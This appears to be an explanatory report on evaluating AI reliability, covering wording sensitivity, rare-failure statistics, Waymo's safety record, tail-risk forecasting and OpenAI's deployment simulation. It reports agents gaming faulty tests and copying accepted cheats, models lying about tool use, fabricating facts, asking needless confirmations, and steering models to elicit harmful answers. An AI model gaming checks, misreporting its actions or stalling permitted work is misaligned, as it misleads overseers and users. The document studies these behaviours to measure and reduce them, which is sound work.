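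Model rankings also became more stable. For four openly available models on the same questions, the average rank correlation between two versions of the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the usual grader already recognises equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either grading method. This supports the argument that rigid grading is the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also found that accepting several phrasings of each answer option narrowed the gaps in models' scores between languages.

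A stable average can still hide many changed answers. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. The answers were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. More than a quarter of the questions therefore got a right answer under some instructions and a wrong one under others, though the paper presents these figures as evidence of robustness. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average, but they still matter to a customer whose request gets the wrong answer.

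The two sides also don't always measure the same thing. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while the study of school science questions changed the question itself. A language model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to the wording of its instructions, as *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) discusses. But in the tests by Hua and colleagues, two judges gave similar results and agreed closely with people.

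The two Princeton benchmarks use different grading methods. *τ-bench* checks whether the final state of the database is correct, so an unusual phrase in the agent's reply can't make it fail. GAIA requires an almost exact match with a short answer, and the losses from rewording were larger there. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the larger losses to GAIA's open-ended tasks, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search. Strict grading could also explain part of the difference, and regrading the same GAIA answers by meaning would help show how much.

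The rewordings may also be at fault. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and its rewording names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other rewordings could just as easily lose a detail, and the clean-up, as described, removed only formatting and very short versions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of models' decisions in dilemmas, used a stricter procedure. Two language models checked every rewording for equal meaning, and the researchers dropped any that either one rejected. On the 262 of 285 prompts that remained, none of the four models tested showed a reliable change in behaviour. The study measured choices instead of accuracy, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows how to screen out rewordings that change the meaning.

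An assessor can separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. The shop might run 100 requests twice in their original wording and find that 8 end differently the second time. If 14 end differently when the second run uses a checked rewording, the new wording probably accounts for about 6 of them. This comparison can detect the effect even if average accuracy is the same in every run. The shop can grade the outcomes by checking the refunds in its test database.

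### Agents that see one another's work

All of these tests run one agent at a time. In deployment, agents increasingly check, continue or copy the work of others, and Rabanser and colleagues leave this for future research. One danger is that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against simply multiplying their individual failure rates. If three agents each miss 10% of wrong refunds independently, only 0.1% will get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 10% will.

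An agent may also behave differently because of what it has seen others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agent sessions, most of them with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

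When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record without the sentence. An assessor who tests an agent with slightly different instructions from those used in deployment could therefore miss most of the cheating.

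Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat worked well only when the record didn't label the cheat as accepted. Despite the warnings, 20% of agents cheated without that label and 82% cheated with it.

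Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. Even though the record for the second problem was empty, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen a cheat accepted. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in four rounds. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

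Models also differed. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

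The experiments that changed only the label are good evidence that acceptance matters. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest work could not pass, which may explain why many copied rejected cheats. Presentation mattered too, as cheating rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60 when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as a piece of code. Attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. The results show that testing agents individually can badly underestimate cheating. But they don't give a rate to expect in a customer-service team, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

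The shop could measure that rate for its own agents if they share a log of past decisions. It would run the same undeserved claims with four versions of the log: empty, containing only correct decisions, containing one wrong refund marked "approved", and containing the same refund marked "reversed after audit". If wrong payments increase even when the refund is marked as reversed, the shop should delete wrong decisions from the log instead of only relabeling them.

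## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

An agent can pass every planned test and still make wrong payments too rarely for the tests to catch. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 randomly chosen requests without a wrong payment. The shop can work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, though it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

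1. Find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −3.00.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, a run of n tests would have a better than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3 ÷ n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when all n tests are clean. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two to about 6.3 ÷ n.

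The tests have to be independent and resemble real use. If the shop writes ten versions of each of 100 requests, the agent may handle all ten versions alike. The 1,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests would, and the bound is closer to 3%. Rare triggers are also easy to miss. If one conversation in 20,000 contains a false claim that a manager has approved the refund, 1,000 random conversations have a 95% chance of including none. The shop would need about 60,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

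### How many miles a driverless car needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a test. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To support the claim that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at an average of 25 miles per hour.

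This is the least demanding case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate to within 20%, and how far to show that its rate is 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real).

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
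|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is calculated from the margin of error, which, as a share of the failure rate, is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of failures. A margin of 20% therefore takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 failures. A safer fleet has to drive farther to have that many failures. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone and need other methods, such as simulation. Engineers have the same problem with the failure rates required in aviation.

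### Waymo's record and the freeway closure

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. With 180 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 15%, so chance can't explain the difference.

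The evidence on deaths is weaker, even though Waymo's distance is close to 275 million miles. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles. This is an excellent result for serious injuries and deaths together, but it can't by itself show that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

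The size of the improvement also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 is nearly five times the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used. It covers city streets, gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, and corrects for crashes not reported to the police. It also counts vehicles in injury crashes, while the national rate counts injured people. These choices make the comparison fairer, but other reasonable choices would give a somewhat different percentage. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

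On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited a car that tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

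The crash statistics measure a different kind of failure from this incident, so the two are consistent. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its count of injury crashes. The regulator was concerned about what could happen the next time a car entered a closure with workers in it.

The crash statistics also mostly cover roads other than freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had driven on them in only five of its 13 operating areas. Even if the comparison included freeways, closures would barely affect the average. Suppose a car meets one closure every million miles, enters one in ten of those it meets, and injures somebody in one of every 50 it enters. That would add 0.002 injury crashes per million miles to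 a rate of 0.67, which is too little to notice, even though a car that enters a tenth of the closures it meets clearly has a serious defect.

Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake at the same place, as these three apparently did, so their miles can't all be treated as independent tests. A human who misreads a closure is driving only one car, but a fault in shared software can affect every car that arrives until the company fixes the fault or closes the route.

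The software also changes. In a message quoted in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini points out that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. If a new version has driven 5 million miles without a serious injury, its rate could, on that evidence alone, be as high as 0.6 per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 0.21. It would need about 14 million miles without one to support a claim that it is no worse than human drivers. Miles from earlier versions are still relevant if little has changed, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement. Changes also don't always fix the problem. Waymo had already taken corrective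 action after similar incidents in May, but the regulator said its cars kept entering construction zones.

### Getting more information from each query

A driverless car either crashes on a given mile or doesn't, but a language model can give different answers to the same query, so a tester can learn more from one query by asking it many times. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows a given behaviour.

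A single answer reveals little about this probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five openly available models 313 requests for harmful help. They first collected one answer to each request by having the model choose the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each. Most of these models would have looked very safe in an ordinary test. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single answer, but it complied at least once in 10,000 answers with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

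Small elicitation probabilities can still add up to a large risk. If n users each send one query, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 users each send a query with a failure probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to cause a failure, and a larger deployment is likely to include queries with even higher probabilities. The method estimates how quickly the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

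### The forecast step by step

1. Draw a test set of m queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each one.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher probability always gives a higher score. For example, 0.1% becomes −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record S, the share of test queries that score at least that high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth highest.
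5. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln S = a × ψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
6. Extend the line to the score, Q, that one query in n should reach, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.
7. Convert Q back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

For step 6, S is 1 ÷ n, and ln(1 ÷ n) is −ln n. The line therefore gives −ln n = a × Q + b, and solving for Q gives:

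Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The paper prints ln n − b instead of ln n + b. The minus sign doesn't follow from the previous line or agree with the derivation in the appendix, and it changes the result. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58.

| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability |
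|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 12.9% |

The worst of 100,000 deployment queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, though the printed formula would give 99%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this type partly by analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that every behaviour will follow such a line, so the main evidence for the method is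 its results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results in much larger sets. Their method uses only the ten most extreme queries in each test set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which is equivalent to a log-normal model of −ln p and relies on typical queries.

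The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, even if every forecast in the 72% missed by a full factor of ten. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

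Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The new method's forecast of the highest probability was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For forecasts covering 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the new method's average error from 2.2 to 1.3, while the baseline's stayed at about 2.

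Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities. A real user could get the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when assuming that the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest. The forecasts also correctly predicted three quarters of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in testing to above 50% in deployment. However, these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were higher to begin with.

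The method also worked for ordinary instructions not designed to cause harm. The researchers generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions with one undesirable option. The method's average error for the highest probability was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

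A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a model needs more work before release. But the forecast is accurate to the nearest power of ten at best, and Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, so forecasting their failures would require extrapolating much further than anyone has checked.

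### When test queries differ from real ones

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. It accounts for a larger number of queries but not for a change in what people ask.

People who want a model to misbehave can break this assumption by learning from failed attempts and sharing successful ones. No line fitted to the shop's earlier conversations would have predicted the jump in false claims of a manager's approval after somebody posted the trick on a forum. Users may also find new purposes for a model as it improves. If a developer changes the model or its standing instructions, the elicitation probabilities change too, even if users keep sending the same queries.

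Small differences in wording can matter just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated elicitation probability for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A test set written in a researcher's careful prose could therefore poorly predict failures for users who phrase things differently. When Angell and colleagues mixed all the wordings and split them at random, estimates from 30% of the queries predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This supports forecasting for more queries from the same source, but the random split didn't test forecasts for a new source.

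The line can also fail when the source stays the same, if the dangerous queries are too rare to appear in the test set. Suppose the refund agent almost always pays when a customer claims a manager's approval and almost never makes a wrong payment otherwise. A test set of 1,000 conversations will probably contain no such claim, so the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary requests. The line will then reflect only how ordinary requests go wrong and miss the failure that costs the shop most. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases.

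Developers can reduce these problems by drawing test queries from a small trial release or by replaying past users' conversations with the new model. They can also update the forecast during deployment, as Jones and colleagues suggest, to reflect what users are currently asking.

### Searching for failures and reweighting them

An assessor who already suspects what causes a failure doesn't have to wait for it to turn up. The assessor can simulate the suspected conditions far more often than they occur in practice, count the failures, and then reduce each one's weight to match its real frequency. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With k simulated cases:

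estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × sum over the failures of (real probability of the case ÷ its probability in the simulation)

Suppose the shop simulates 1,000 conversations and puts an undeserved claim with the false approval in half of them. In reality, one conversation in 20,000 contains such a claim, so each failure of this kind gets a weight of (1 ÷ 20,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 2), or 1 in 10,000. If the agent pays 400 of these 500 claims, the estimated rate is (400 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000), or 40 wrong payments per million conversations. The shop would need about 10 million ordinary conversations to observe 400 such failures.

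The estimate is only as accurate as the figure used for the claim's real frequency. If one real conversation in 100 contains the claim, the failure rate is 8,000 per million, even though the simulation and the agent haven't changed. Reweighting also can't correct for simulated customers who argue less cleverly than real ones.

The simulation also has to be able to produce every kind of failure that can occur in use, because the estimate leaves out any failure that never appears in it. For the same reason, a search concentrated on one failure leaves the others poorly measured. The shop's other 500 conversations contained no false claim and produced no wrong payment. By the 3 ÷ n rule, up to 0.6% of such conversations could still end in a wrong payment. That is 6,000 per million, or 150 times the estimate for the trick. To bring this bound down to 40 per million, the shop would need 75,000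 conversations without the trick and with no wrong payments.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They hold the query fixed and make the model itself more likely to fail:

1. Record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and calculate the average difference between the two.
2. Add a multiple of this difference to the model's internal activity while it answers. This produces an altered version that gives harmful answers much more often.
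3. Sample answers from the altered version and have another AI model judge which are harmful.
4. Divide each harmful answer's probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. Add up the results and divide by the total number of answers sampled.

If 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original model, the elicitation probability is (200 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 4,000), or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would have had a 5% chance of producing any harmful answers.

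The alteration must not be too strong. If the altered model writes answers that the original would almost never give, most of the weights are close to zero and a few large ones determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the queries to choose the alteration's strength. They also blended the two models' word probabilities and switched to the original model after the first part of an answer. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

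This greatly reduces the compute needed for the second step of Jones and colleagues' forecast, which requires an elicitation probability for every test query. But the comparison left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how accurate the smallest estimates are. Some of the paper's estimates are below one in a billion, and these are safer to read as "extremely unlikely" than as measured rates.

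The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a buyer of a commercial model usually doesn't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason at length before answering. The method measures how often the judge would call an answer harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have a failure rate of about one in 1,000, ten times the rate in the example. For rates this low, people should check a sample of the answers the judge flags.

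## Comparing forecasts with results in deployment

The failure rate that the shop estimated for its refund agent is a forecast, and so is any other robustness score that somebody uses to decide about deployment. To find out whether such a number predicts anything, the shop has to record it, put the agent to work and measure the same thing in use:

1. Before release, write down the forecast, such as 150 wrong refunds per 10,000 requests in the second and third weeks.
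2. Fix the method of measurement, including the definition of a wrong refund and the instructions for whoever grades the decisions.
3. After release, draw a random sample of the agent's real decisions and grade them by the same method.
4. Divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller. A result of 1 means the forecast was exact, and 2 means it was double or half the real rate.
5. Do the same for a simple rival forecast, usually that the new system will fail as often as the old one.

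It is easy to forget to compare a forecast with the assumption that nothing will change. If the old agent's rate was 160 and the real rate turns out to be 165, the shop would have done better with that assumption than with the forecast of 150, even though the forecast was off by a factor of only 1.1. A single forecast can also be right by luck, so an assessor needs many comparisons, across systems or kinds of failure, before relying on a metric.

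### The Epic sepsis model

A model can perform much worse at a particular hospital than its developer reported. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, also supplied a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported.

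The alerts performed worse than that AUC might suggest. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Some of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis, since hospitals can identify it in several ways. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't describe the current version. But many hospitals were already using the old version when the comparison appeared, and any of them could have run the same check on its own records before adopting it.

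### Replaying conversations with a new model

A hospital can test a sepsis model on past patients because the model's output doesn't change what the records contain. A chatbot's replies do affect what users write next, which makes old conversations harder to reuse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI, where they work, deals with this. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past users' conversations with a new model before release and replaces only one reply in each:

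1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

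The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account details and other identifying information. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so its forecasts cover only part of what OpenAI's models do.

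They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome.

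The team also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The abstract's count of three earlier releases includes GPT-5, which supplied only past conversations and a baseline.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Needless confirmation" means the model asks the user to confirm something instead of doing the task. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

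| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
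| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which became three times as common although the simulation had predicted a decline. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

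The median error over all 20 kinds, calculated from the paper's results, was a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same median for the GPT-5.4 and retrospective forecasts together. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

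These errors are less impressive next to the rival forecast, which is that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Assuming no change would also have given a median error of about 1.5, with 13 of 20 forecasts within a factor of two. The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts for three models. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gives the common kinds high rates and the rare kinds low rates will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

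In their registered test, the researchers compared forecasts by a score that measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right. For a forecast rate p, and K faulty replies among N:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, where lower is better, was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the study's main hypothesis. The average depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour, because being off by a given factor raises the score more when the misbehaviour is frequent. Compared with the no-change forecast, the simulation's excellent forecast for lying about tools roughly offset its worse one for fabricated facts, and its error on calculator hacking then made its average the worse of the two.

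### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, OpenAI usually compares it with older ones on challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. A new model's failure rate on these prompts is a poor direct estimate of its failure rate in use, because the prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. But if it does better on them than the old model, the hope is that it also misbehaves less in use.

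The researchers compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content for which both were available. Over three changes of model, this gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. It was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common although the simulation had predicted a decline.

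The gap is evidence for the simulation, but it rests on few cases. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the researchers count as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 changes and the prompts on 7 of 10. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rise in extremism from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of only a few replies. Nine of the 13 changes also come from the retrospective forecasts.

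An assessor also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

An assessor can also use the challenging prompts to forecast the rate itself, by fitting a line that relates earlier models' results on the prompts to their real rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were closer than these prompt-based ones for six of the nine kinds (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat that as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the results. Before the correction, the simulation was closer for eight of the nine.

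These results support using simulation mainly to detect large changes. When a new model is much like the old one, last month's failure rates predict its failures about as well as simulation does. Simulation also needs no special set of prompts for each fault.

An automated search of a simulated deployment may also detect faults that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed it before release. They ran the search afterwards, and the fault was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the search would find new faults.

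### Where the errors came from

A forecast by replay can fail because the simulation differs from the live service, or because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one. The researchers separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after release:

- Comparing that simulation with GPT-5.4's real rates measures the effect of the artificial setting, since the conversations and the model are the same.
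- Comparing it with the simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations measures the effect of the change in users' messages, since the model and the setting are the same.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the artificial setting. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software they used to generate replies, which they have since fixed. They can use the next forecast to check whether the fix works.

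The mix of messages still affects how often a model misbehaves. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. Even so, it suggests that a developer should replay the most recent conversations, whereas this study sampled from several months.

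### Agents that use tools

Replay is harder when the system takes actions as well as producing text. Suppose the shop replays last month's requests with a new refund agent. The old agent looked up an order, found it unpaid and stopped. The new one may ask for the customer's payment history, which nobody requested at the time and which may have changed since. The shop can't safely run an untested agent on the live payment system, because the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict.

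Williams and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent made the same request as the old one, it could receive the same response, including any temporary fault.

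To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it which was real. The simulated version passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real rates.

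Both checks test realism rather than the accuracy of forecasts for a new model. The paper predicts how GPT-5.5 will behave as a coding agent but doesn't compare those predictions with its later behaviour. A new agent may also take very different steps from the old one, which makes the original conversation less useful. OpenAI already uses such simulations in its safety reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

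### Using public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations that deployment simulation needs. An outside assessor could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

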